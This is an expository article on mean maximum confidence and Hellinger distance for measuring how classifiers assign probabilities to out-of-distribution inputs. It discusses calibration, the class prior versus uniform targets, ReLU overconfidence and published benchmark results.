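# Mean maximum confidence and Hellinger distance as measures of out-of-distribution calibration

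## Confidence, calibration and three kinds of unfamiliar input

Researchers use mean maximum confidence and Hellinger distance to judge the probabilities that a classifier gives for inputs unlike its training data. A classifier is a program that learns from examples whose classes are known, then sorts new inputs (photographs, patient records, rows of a spreadsheet) into a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers output a probability for each class as well as a single answer, and people may act on those probabilities. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a diagnosis network that should pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low.

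That arrangement works only if the probabilities are reliable. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. There is a standard way to check the probabilities for in-distribution inputs, but it often doesn't work for OOD inputs, and it is not always clear what a good probability for an OOD input would be.

### From scores to probabilities

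A neural network for K classes first computes K raw scores, known as logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

A network with the classes cat, dog and truck might give a photograph the scores 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, about 23.80, gives the probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network's answer is "cat", and its confidence is the largest probability, 0.844. Because the probabilities add up to 1, confidence can never fall below 1/K for K classes, which is one third here.

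Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so confidence can be high even when every class scores low. Scores of −7, −9 and −10 give the same 0.844 for "cat" as the original scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that softmax probabilities are relative scores among the known classes and need not measure whether an input belongs to any of them. The exponential also makes confidence rise quickly. Doubling the original scores to 6, 2 and 0 raises the probability of "cat" to 0.980. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, blame this rapid growth for many of the wrong answers that networks give with high confidence.

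### What calibration means

The posterior is the set of probabilities of all the classes given one input. The model outputs a predicted posterior. The process that generates the data determines the true posterior, which is unknown outside simulations.

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues write this as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the correct one and P̂ the confidence. The model provides the confidence, but counting correct predictions requires the correct label for each input. Two inputs rarely get exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers group predictions of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, which takes many labels.

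A network's average confidence can differ greatly from its accuracy even on ordinary test data. Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of an old five-layer network was close to its accuracy on a 100-class image task. A 110-layer network was more accurate on the same task, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy.

A calibrated classifier can still get every probability wrong. Suppose it gives a confidence of 0.8 to 100 inputs, and the true probability is 1.0 for half of them and 0.6 for the other half. About 80 answers will be correct, so calibration is perfect, but each probability is off by 0.2. Hellinger distance measures agreement with the true posterior, which is a stricter standard than agreement with frequencies.

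Calibration also depends on the population of inputs. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this with temperature scaling, a correction that divides all the scores by one number fitted on held-out labelled data. The corrected networks were well calibrated on ordinary and slightly distorted test images, but their calibration error increased significantly as the distortions grew stronger.

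### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for any input outside the training distribution, so the term covers situations that have little in common. For judging a model's probabilities, the most important difference between these situations is whether a correct label exists.

Under **covariate shift**, the inputs change but still belong to the known classes, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, formally defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), between training and test, while the distribution of labels given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) creates such inputs by applying 15 types of corruption, including defocus blur, motion blur and several sorts of noise, at five severities each, to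 labelled ImageNet photographs. Each corrupted photograph keeps its original label, so researchers can measure accuracy and calibration just as they would on ordinary test data.

Blur fits the formal definition a little loosely. Heavy blur destroys information, so the correct probability of "dog" given the blurred pixels should fall, even though the label has not changed. Ovadia and colleagues therefore want predictions to become more uncertain as the shift increases, assuming that the shift lowers accuracy.

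**Unknown-class inputs.** CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, and Ovadia and colleagues both test networks trained on CIFAR-10 with images from SVHN. The correct label for a picture of a 7 is not among the network's ten classes.

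The ordinary notion of calibration fails here because every answer is wrong. The frequency of correct answers is zero, so a calibrated confidence would also have to be zero, but with ten classes the highest softmax probability cannot go below 0.1. Ovadia and colleagues therefore drop accuracy for these inputs and use only the predictions, reporting the distribution of confidence and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes.

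**Empty-region inputs.** Researchers can also generate test points where there are almost no training data. Dey, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels*, do this for 45 tables of numerical data. They scale each table so that the training row farthest from the origin lies at distance 1, then draw 1,000 points at random from spheres around the data, with radii increasing from 1 to 5. Such points may be impossible in reality, such as a patient aged 400 with negative blood pressure. They have no correct label because they did not come from the process that produces labelled cases. Whether they still have correct *class probabilities* depends on what one assumes about regions without data.

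The last two kinds overlap. House numbers lie in a part of the space of possible images that contains few photographs of animals or vehicles. But an unknown class can also lie among the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The internal values from which the network computes its scores were much the same for dogs as for cats, and a method that looks for unusual internal values was barely better than chance at detecting the dogs.

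Papers differ in how they treat covariate shift. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats it mostly as a test of how well a model generalizes, and unknown classes as the main target of detection. *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes a detection method, counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution because the classifier should still be able to classify them.

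A figure for "confidence on OOD data" means little unless the kind of data is specified. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, low confidence is desirable on a house number, which belongs to none of its classes, but is often a defect on a mildly blurred dog. Li and colleagues measured this conflict by comparing an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained using outlier exposure, a technique that also teaches the network to spread its probability evenly across the classes when shown unrelated images. The second network was better at detecting most of the unknown classes they tried, but its accuracy on covariate-shifted images was more than 10% lower.

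### Detecting an unfamiliar input and giving it the right probabilities

Much of the work on OOD inputs aims to detect them. A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score falls below some threshold. The score can be the model's confidence, as in the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. Detection requires only that unfamiliar inputs score lower than familiar ones.

The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every threshold, the curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly drawn in-distribution input scores higher than a randomly drawn OOD input. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

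Suppose three familiar inputs have confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and three unfamiliar ones have 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60. Of the nine pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input, the familiar input has the higher confidence in all but one (0.80 against 0.90), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. If the familiar confidences change to 0.999, 0.998 and 0.996, and the unfamiliar ones to 0.997, 0.995 and 0.994, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but average confidence on the unfamiliar inputs rises from 0.73 to above 0.99.

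Real classifiers behave like this. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed images of random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found a mean confidence of 91%, far too high for the probability that noise is a particular digit. The AUROC was still 0.90, because genuine digits tended to get even higher confidence. Dey and colleagues report a more extreme case for ACET, a method by Hein and colleagues that trains a network to give low confidence on noise. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, its AUROC was 0.98. Yet its confidence on the house numbers exceeded one tenth, the value that Dey and colleagues regard as correct there, by 0.90 on average, so it was practically 1 on nearly every house number. If both figures come from the same confidences, ACET separates the two datasets by differences within a narrow range just below 1.

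A detector's score can also be poorly calibrated as a probability that the input is familiar, which is distinct from the class probabilities. One detector in *phepy* (2025), a set of visual benchmarks, reached an area under the curve of 1 even though its scores were too low overall as probabilities of familiarity.

So good detection does not imply good probabilities. Dey and colleagues hold that the reverse does follow, that a well-calibrated model can perform detection and that calibration is the harder task, much as regression is harder than classification. This seems too strong, because good probabilities lead to good detection when most familiar inputs are unambiguous, but not in general. Suppose two equally common classes overlap. For a familiar input halfway between them, the true posterior is one half for each class, which is also the output that Dey and colleagues want for an input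 far away from all data. A model with perfect probabilities would give both inputs the same confidence, so no threshold on confidence could tell them apart. Li and colleagues found something close to this in practice. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and networks rightly spread their probability over more than one of them. When the networks' uncertainty was used to separate these photographs from images of unknown classes, the AUROC was only around 0.6.

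Both measures concern the probabilities themselves rather than their ranking. Mean maximum confidence is a classifier's average confidence over a chosen set of test inputs, which don't need labels. Hellinger distance measures how far the predicted posterior is from the true one across all the classes, so it requires knowing the true posterior. Dey and colleagues report both measures on simulated data, for which they specified the data-generating process.

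## What the right answer is where there are no data

To judge whether a model's confidence on an OOD input is too high, we need to know what it should have been. On ordinary test data, we can use the labels to work this out. Far from the training data there may be no labels, and researchers disagree about the correct output. Dey and colleagues want the model to output the class prior, which is the share of each class before seeing the input. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, want the uniform distribution, which gives each of K classes a probability of 1/K. The true posterior is another candidate, since it can exist even where there are too few data to estimate it. If an input belongs to none of the classes, there may be no correct probabilities.

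The prior and the uniform distribution are the same when the classes are balanced. Dey and colleagues assume balanced classes in their image experiments, so those results can't be used to choose between the two. But if two classes are split 90:10, confidence far from the data should be 0.9 if the prior is the right answer and 0.5 if the uniform distribution is.

### The class prior

The argument for the prior starts from Bayes' rule:

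P(y | x) = f_y(x) P(y) / [f_1(x) P(1) + … + f_K(x) P(K)]

Here P(y) is the prior of class y, and f_y(x) is its class-conditional density, which measures how concentrated the inputs of that class are around x. Dey and colleagues divide the input space into a region where the training distribution has high density and everything else. Inside that region, they want the true posterior. Outside it, they see no evidence for one class over another, so they give every class the same density c. The numerator is then c·P(y), and the denominator is c because the priors add up to 1, so the posterior is P(y).

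The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the densities are equal. Densities can be low under every class and still differ, and Bayes' rule depends only on their ratios. Suppose two equally common classes have densities of 0.000001 and 0.000000001 at some point. Both are practically zero, but the first is a thousand times the second, so the posterior of the denser class is 0.999. Dividing both densities by a million would not change this posterior.

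A better argument for the prior rests on weaker assumptions. Suppose someone has no idea which of two classes is denser around x: either could be a thousand times denser than the other, with equal probability. The expected density is then the same for both classes. If their priors are 0.9 and 0.1, an input from the population that lands at x belongs to the first class with probability 0.9, because a person who doesn't know the densities should put their expected values into Bayes' rule. So the prior is the right answer for anyone whose ignorance is symmetric between the classes, but ignorance is seldom symmetric. A point just beyond the edge of one class's data is nearer to that class than to the others, which is some evidence about the densities. The argument also depends on the input coming from the same population as the training data, whereas Dey and colleagues draw their tabular test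 points at random from spheres.

Their own classifier is designed to reach the prior far from the training data. It estimates the density of each class from a Gaussian bump (a bell-shaped curve) around the nearest group of training points, then adds the same small constant to every class. Far away, the bump vanishes and only the constant remains, so the densities become equal. Dey and colleagues prove that the output converges to the prior as the distance to the nearest training point grows. In the basic form of the method, which lacks the constant, the height of the bump would cancel out of Bayes' rule just as c did. The output would be the class shares within the nearest group, and if that whole group belonged to one class, confidence would be 1 at any distance.

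### The uniform distribution

Meinke and Hein start from a model in which every input comes either from the in-distribution, i, or from an out-distribution, o:

P(y | x) = P(i | x) · P(y | x, i) + P(o | x) · P(y | x, o)

The first term is the classifier's usual softmax output, weighted by the probability that the input is familiar. The second contains the class probabilities for unfamiliar inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1/K because out-distribution data typically have nothing to do with the task. They admit that it may seem strange to give such data class probabilities at all.

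To find the weights, they estimate one density for familiar images and one for unfamiliar images, each as a mixture of Gaussians. They fit the second to 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection that stands in for all possible images, and they treat the two sources as equally likely beforehand. Suppose a network with ten classes gives an image a confidence of 0.99, but the image's density under the unfamiliar distribution is nine times its density under the familiar one. Its probability of being familiar is then 0.1, and the corrected confidence is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.189.

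With this model, Meinke and Hein prove that for any positive ε, no class gets a probability above (1 + ε)/K once an input is far enough from the training data, and they give a formula for that distance. The proof requires every Gaussian in the out-distribution to be wider than every Gaussian in the in-distribution, so that the out-distribution's density falls off more slowly and eventually dominates. The guarantee holds even for ReLU networks, whose confidence otherwise approaches 1 far from the data. But it is not evidence that 1/K is correct, because Meinke and Hein put 1/K into the model themselves, and the same argument would have led to the class prior if they had used that instead.

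One practical reason to prefer the uniform distribution is that mixing it into a classifier's predictions adds the same amount to every class, so the most probable class doesn't change. Meinke and Hein point out that accuracy would therefore not suffer even if the unfamiliar data turned out to belong to the task. Mixing in an unequal prior can change the most probable class. If a network gives the rarer of two classes a probability of 0.9 and the input has a 0.6 probability of being unfamiliar, a prior of 0.1 for that class lowers its probability to 0.42, and the classifier picks the common class instead.

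On the other hand, the uniform distribution depends on how someone chose the classes. CIFAR-10 has six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, so a uniform output gives "animal" a probability of 0.6 for any unfamiliar picture. If we merged the six animals into one class, a uniform output would give "animal" 0.2. The prior gives 0.6 either way, as long as the photographs stay the same.

### The true posterior continued outward

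Neither argument considers what the true posterior is at the point in question. Suppose two equally common classes each produce a single number. Both follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, centred at +1 for the first class and at −1 for the second. The priors cancel, so the logarithm of the odds in favour of the first class is the difference between the two log densities:

log-odds(x) = −(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x

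At x = 3 the log-odds are 6, which gives the first class a probability of 0.998. At x = 5 its probability is 0.99995. Only about 1.1% of the data lie beyond 3, and about one input in 63,000 lies beyond 5, so the true class becomes more certain as the data become sparser. A sample of 10,000 would probably contain nothing beyond 5, but a classifier that returned to the prior of 0.5 there would be badly wrong about any input that did appear. Dey and colleagues face the same conflict in one of their own tests, the Trunk simulation, which draws both classes from Gaussians.

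The log-odds of 2x depend on the exact shape of the tails, which are the hardest part of a distribution to estimate from a sample. The formula therefore does not establish that models should be certain far from the data. The table gives the true probability of the first class under three assumptions, all with equal priors and the same two centres. The Cauchy distribution in the last column is bell-shaped, but its tails fall off much more slowly than a Gaussian's.

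| x | Gaussians of equal width | Second Gaussian twice as wide | Cauchy distributions of equal width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.767 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.667 | 0.773 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.057 | 0.685 |
| 10 | above 0.999999 | below 0.000001 | 0.598 |

If the second class is wider, it eventually becomes the more probable class on both sides, including the side where the first class has its centre. A doubled width would be obvious in a decent sample, but a width only 10% greater is easier to miss and also reverses the answer, at about x = 21. With Cauchy distributions, the ratio of the densities tends to 1, so the posterior returns to the prior and the assumption of Dey and colleagues is correct in the limit.

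Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become certain far from the data. This certainty is correct for Gaussians of equal width, but the networks typically become certain in all three cases, whether or not they should.

The true posterior can also fail to exist. In their two-dimensional simulations, Dey and colleagues draw all the training points from a square and test in the empty ring around it. Every class has a density of exactly zero in the ring, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. One could extend the labeling rule from the square to the ring, but the data-generating process does not determine how.

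### Prior against uniform with imbalanced classes

The class prior differs from the uniform distribution only when the classes are unbalanced, so researchers can only compare the two in that case. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for OOD detection in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*. They argue that several popular detectors implicitly use a uniform output as the sign of an OOD input, and that they should use the class prior instead.

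Jiang and colleagues assume that OOD inputs and the known classes are statistically independent, which implies that the probability of each known class given an OOD input equals its prior. To make the assumption plausible, they describe three ways in which data might arise, with examples such as handwritten digits as the known classes and pictures of clothing as the unknown ones. The assumption is reasonable for digits and clothing, but much less so for an unknown class that resembles a known one, because a picture of a wolf is much stronger evidence for "dog" than for "truck". They also equate the network's softmax output on OOD inputs with these probabilities, although ordinary training doesn't force a network to output the prior on inputs it wasn't trained on.

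They sampled training sets with seven degrees of class imbalance from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with more than 100 photographs in some classes and fewer than 20 in others. They trained networks on these sets and measured how well various detectors separated ImageNet test photographs from four other collections, one of plants, two of scenes and one of textures.

In the most direct test, which used plain confidence, Jiang and colleagues subtracted each class's prior from its softmax probability before taking the maximum. On the most imbalanced training set, this raised the average AUROC only from 0.600 to 0.607. Using the prior helped more with GradNorm, a detector that scores an input by the size of the gradient of a divergence between the uniform distribution and the network's output. Replacing the uniform distribution with the prior raised GradNorm's average AUROC from 0.713 to 0.761.

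The largest gain was for ODIN, a detector based on softmax outputs at a very high temperature, which went from 0.607 to 0.777. Jiang and colleagues multiplied ODIN's score by a factor that depends on how closely the network's output resembles the prior. The resemblance alone also scored 0.777, so the factor seems to account for nearly all of the gain.

These figures come from a single training set. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random training sets of the same imbalance, the gains for GradNorm shrank from 0.087 to 0.025 on the plants and from 0.048 to 0.027 on average over the four collections. The resemblance to the prior weakened more as a detector. Its AUROC on the plants fell from 0.898 to an average of 0.720 and varied a lot between training sets.

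The benefit also varied with class frequency. With one of the scene collections as the OOD data, the prior raised GradNorm's AUROC by 0.07 for photographs from rare classes and lowered it by 0.07 for photographs from common ones. This fits Jiang and colleagues' claim that the original detectors tend to confuse rare classes with OOD inputs.

The prior is probably a better reference than the uniform distribution for detection with imbalanced classes, though by less than the headline results suggest. That doesn't make it the correct probability, because a reference can improve the ranking without accurately describing any OOD input.

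Later papers agree more about the problem than about the remedy. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, also found that different detectors mistake rare-class inputs for OOD inputs, and *MARVEL* (2026) attributes this to networks that are overconfident on common classes and give unreliable scores on rare ones. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) calls the uniform distribution an "ineffective prior" for imbalanced training data. Yet *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still gives a loss that pulls outputs on unrelated images towards the uniform distribution, although its training data are just as imbalanced. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which deals with laser scans, makes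 the narrower objection that Jiang and colleagues' method only works on already trained networks.

### Networks that drift towards the prior

Ordinary networks may move towards the prior without any special method. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) propose in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs approach the optimal constant solution. This is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the class prior, the share of each class among the training labels.

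They tested this on eight datasets, mostly of images, with shifts such as added noise, sketches in place of photographs, and product reviews by different people. To measure the size of a shift, they trained a simple model to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The average divergence between the network's outputs and the constant solution fell as the shift grew, and the results were fairly consistent across three loss functions and several kinds of network.

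Kang and colleagues also propose a mechanism. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector, the bias. Unfamiliar inputs produce internal values that align less well with the weights than those from training inputs, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer and the biases largely determine the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the constant solution.

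Kang and colleagues found exceptions. Images of digits that they had altered to fool the network moved its outputs further from the constant solution. So did one type of noise on photographs of faces, for a network that predicted age. It predicted higher ages as the noise increased, and they suspect that it responded to the uneven texture as it would to wrinkles. The result for product reviews is also weaker support than it looks, because they kept only the shifted examples that the classifier got wrong. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the outputs closer to the prior.

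The drift is compatible with the proof that ReLU networks become certain far away, because the two concern different inputs. The proof applies as an input moves outward without limit, while Kang and colleagues use images, whose pixel values are bounded, and restrict their theory to inputs of length at most 1. The drift is also unreliable for unknown classes. The gaps that Dey and colleagues report for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 imply an average confidence of 0.38 on random noise but 0.97 on house numbers.

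Even where the drift is real, it is little evidence of what the output ought to be. Under the covariate shift that Kang and colleagues study, a sketch of a dog still shows a dog, so the correct output is a high probability for "dog". Falling back on the prior is a useful precaution if the network can no longer recognize the animal, but a better network would recognize it and be confident.

### Inputs with no correct probability

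Inputs from unknown classes pose a more basic problem, because every class the model can choose is wrong. Dey and colleagues still compare the model's confidence with the class prior for these inputs. But if a house number is neither a cat nor a truck, it is hard to see why the right probability of "cat" should be one tenth rather than zero.

The softmax output can be read as the probability of each class given that the input belongs to one of them. This fits the training, in which every example does belong to one. But on this reading, low confidence is not always correct. For a wolf, a confident "dog" is a sensible conditional answer, and the mistake is to treat it as unconditional. For a house number, it hardly makes sense to ask which of the classes it would belong to.

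Another way is to add a class for outliers. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* does this by training the network on unrelated images labelled as class C + 1. An input from an unknown class then has a correct label, and the ideal output gives that label a probability of 1. However, the network can learn the new class only from the outliers the researchers collected.

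How much the choice of target matters depends on what people do with the probabilities. In one of the tests by Kang and colleagues, a system earns 1 for a correct answer, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. With confidence p, the expected reward for answering is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, so the system should answer only if p is above 0.8. With ten balanced classes, the prior and the uniform distribution both give each class 0.1, and the system abstains. With two classes split 90:10, it still abstains under the uniform distribution, but under the prior it answers, because the larger class has probability 0.9. Answering earns 0.5 on average if the unfamiliar inputs belong to the two classes in the usual proportions, but loses 4 every time if they belong to neither.

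Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict these rewards directly instead of class probabilities. With this training, the constant solution on CIFAR-10 is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, and the networks abstained more often as the shift grew. The experiments covered only covariate shift, but predicting rewards would also suit unknown classes, where the correct values are known to be −4 for every class and 0 for abstaining.

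## Mean maximum confidence: definition, findings and choice of test inputs

To compute mean maximum confidence (MMC), we take the largest class probability that a model gives for each input in a test set and average these values. For n inputs x_1, …, x_n,

MMC = [max_k p_k(x_1) + … + max_k p_k(x_n)] / n

The formula for MMC doesn't use labels, so we can compute MMC on images of house numbers, random noise or any other input the classifier accepts. With K classes, MMC lies between 1/K and 1, as does the confidence on each input.

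MMC takes the highest class probability for each input before averaging over inputs, so it doesn't show whether a model puts all unfamiliar inputs into one class or spreads them over many. For example, if a model gives two classes the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 for one input, and 0.1 and 0.9 for another, MMC is 0.9, although the average prediction is 0.5 for each class.

An MMC of 1/K means that every output was uniform, and an MMC of 1 means that every output was certain. Values in between are harder to interpret. With ten classes, an MMC of 0.55 could come from a confidence of 0.55 on every input, or from 0.1 on half of them and 1 on the other half. A value close to 1/K still limits the number of confident outputs, because the share of inputs with a confidence of at least c is at most (MMC − 1/K)/(c − 1/K). If MMC is 0.11 with ten classes, at most 1.25% of the inputs can have a confidence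 of 0.9 or above.

### Why ReLU networks become certain far away

Hein and colleagues proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings an ordinary ReLU network's confidence in some class as close to 1 as we like. They used MMC to study this defect.

The proof relies on the fact that such a network computes a piecewise linear function. A ReLU unit passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so it is linear on either side of a boundary. A network has finitely many units, so their boundaries divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

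Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it outward along a straight line from the origin. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave a region and enter it again later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually reach an outer region and stay there. From then on the score of class k is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k is the row of weights for class k in that region. The class with the largest v_k · x gains on every other class at a constant rate, so softmax gives it a probability that tends to 1.

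Suppose there are two classes, with scores of 0.5α and 0.3α + 2. At α = 1, the second class has the higher score and a probability of 0.86. The scores are equal at α = 10, and at α = 50 the first class has a probability of 0.9997. The constant 2 determines the prediction near the data, but at α = 50 the difference between the α terms outweighs it, and the network is almost certain of the other class.

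The theorem requires that no region has two identical rows of weights, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing all the scores by a fixed number slows the approach to 1 without changing the limit. However, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalization, which rescales the values in a layer separately for each input, keeps the scores bounded. Confidence then can't tend to 1, but it can still be very high. For example, if one of ten classes scores 10 higher than each of the others, its probability is 0.9996.

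Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function (RBF) networks, in which each score is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps centred on the training inputs:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from all the training inputs every bump vanishes, so all the scores tend to zero and softmax gives each class 1/K. The theorem also says how far is far enough. Every probability is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training input is at least

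(1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where A measures how much the bump weights of any two classes differ in total. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, this distance is about 2.2. The limit is 1/K only because these scores contain no constant terms. If we added the logarithm of each class's prior to its score, the same argument would give the class prior as the limit.

RBF networks have not replaced ReLU networks, partly because they are hard to train. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) give this as the reason such methods remain little explored. Their benchmark in *What classifiers know what they don't?*, which has 266 image classes, includes a version of the idea that replaces each score z with exp(−z²) before the softmax. One difficulty is that the new scores all lie between 0 and 1, so unless something rescales them, no class can get a probability above about 0.01.

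### MMC under three training methods

The theorem concerns inputs whose values can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues therefore tested whether networks are also overconfident on images, and whether different training could prevent it. They used four training sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They trained a network on each set in three ways.

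Plain training used only the labelled images. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) filled half of every training batch with noise images and penalized the network for confidence on them. Hein and colleagues made the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast. ACET, the third method, searched around each noise image for the version on which the network was most confident, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and penalized confidence on that version instead.

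The table gives the results for the networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Altered noise" is noise that Hein and colleagues changed by up to 0.3 per pixel to raise the network's confidence, with a longer search than they used in training. AUROC measures how well confidence separates each set from the CIFAR-10 test images.

| Test images | Plain: MMC | Plain: AUROC | CEDA: MMC | CEDA: AUROC | ACET: MMC | ACET: AUROC |
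|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (in-distribution) | 0.949 | – | 0.946 | – | 0.948 | – |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.327 | 0.978 | 0.263 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.761 | 0.850 | 0.764 | 0.852 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.738 | 0.872 | 0.735 | 0.864 | 0.745 | 0.858 |
| ImageNet without similar classes | 0.757 | 0.858 | 0.749 | 0.853 | 0.744 | 0.859 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
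| Altered noise | 1.000 | 0.035 | 0.985 | 0.032 | 0.112 | 0.999 |

On noise, CEDA reached an MMC of 0.100, the lowest possible for ten classes. But this was an easy test, because the test noise came from the same process as the training noise. When Hein and colleagues altered the noise images slightly, MMC rose to 0.985, so at least 85% of the images had a near neighbour on which the network's confidence was above 0.9. Random sampling doesn't reveal such neighbours if they are rare, so the MMC on random noise measures typical confidence, not the worst case.

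ACET largely closed this gap on CIFAR-10, as expected, since it trains on altered noise. On MNIST, CEDA alone was enough, with an MMC on altered noise of 0.102, lower than ACET's 0.162.

Neither method made a noticeable difference on CIFAR-100, where MMC was about 0.76 for all three networks. CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs of objects, much like CIFAR-10, and a network seems to learn little about such images from training on noise. Hein and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the digit classifiers, where ACET reduced MMC from 0.654 to 0.239 on pictures of clothing, but only from 0.821 to 0.752 on handwritten letters.

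A single figure for MMC on OOD data can therefore depend heavily on which test sets are included. Across the five unaltered OOD sets in the table, plain training averages 0.777 and CEDA 0.534, which looks like a large improvement. Without noise and house numbers, the averages are 0.753 and 0.748.

A low MMC may also come from a network that has low confidence on everything. A network that always output 1/K would get the lowest possible MMC on any OOD set and would be useless. The plain network trained on CIFAR-100 had an MMC of 0.570 on house numbers, well below the 0.800 of its CIFAR-10 counterpart, but its AUROC was also lower, at 0.710 against 0.850. It was also much less confident on its own test images, where its MMC was 0.751. Part of the difference comes from the number of classes, since with 100 classes confidence can fall to 0.01. MMC on OOD inputs is hard to interpret without the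 number of classes and the MMC on in-distribution inputs.

Hein and colleagues also altered ordinary test images to raise confidence, changing each pixel by up to 0.1 for CIFAR-10. The MMC on these images was 1.000 with plain training and 0.633 with ACET. They count the reduction as a benefit, and it probably is when the network's answer is wrong. But the images began as photographs of the ten classes, so each has a correct answer, and high confidence in that answer would be fine. MMC can't separate the two cases because it doesn't depend on which class the network chose.

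The result for ACET on house numbers is hard to reconcile with later work. Hein and colleagues report an MMC of 0.263, whereas the gap that Dey and colleagues report for the same method and datasets implies an average confidence of practically 1. Differences in the networks or their training might explain the discrepancy, or one of the calculations might contain an error. Both groups report an AUROC of 0.98, but this doesn't help decide between the explanations, because AUROC depends only on how the confidences rank.

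### Scaling noise until the network is certain

Hein and colleagues also tested the theorem directly. They multiplied each of 10,000 random noise images by a growing factor and recorded the smallest factor at which confidence reached 99.9%. The table gives the median factor.

| Training data | Plain | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 |
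| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

They could always make the networks certain, including those trained with ACET. ACET raised the factor enormously on MNIST, moderately on CIFAR-10 and not at all on CIFAR-100, although its MMC on ordinary noise was the lowest possible on all three. Low confidence within the range of valid images therefore does not reliably predict low confidence outside it.

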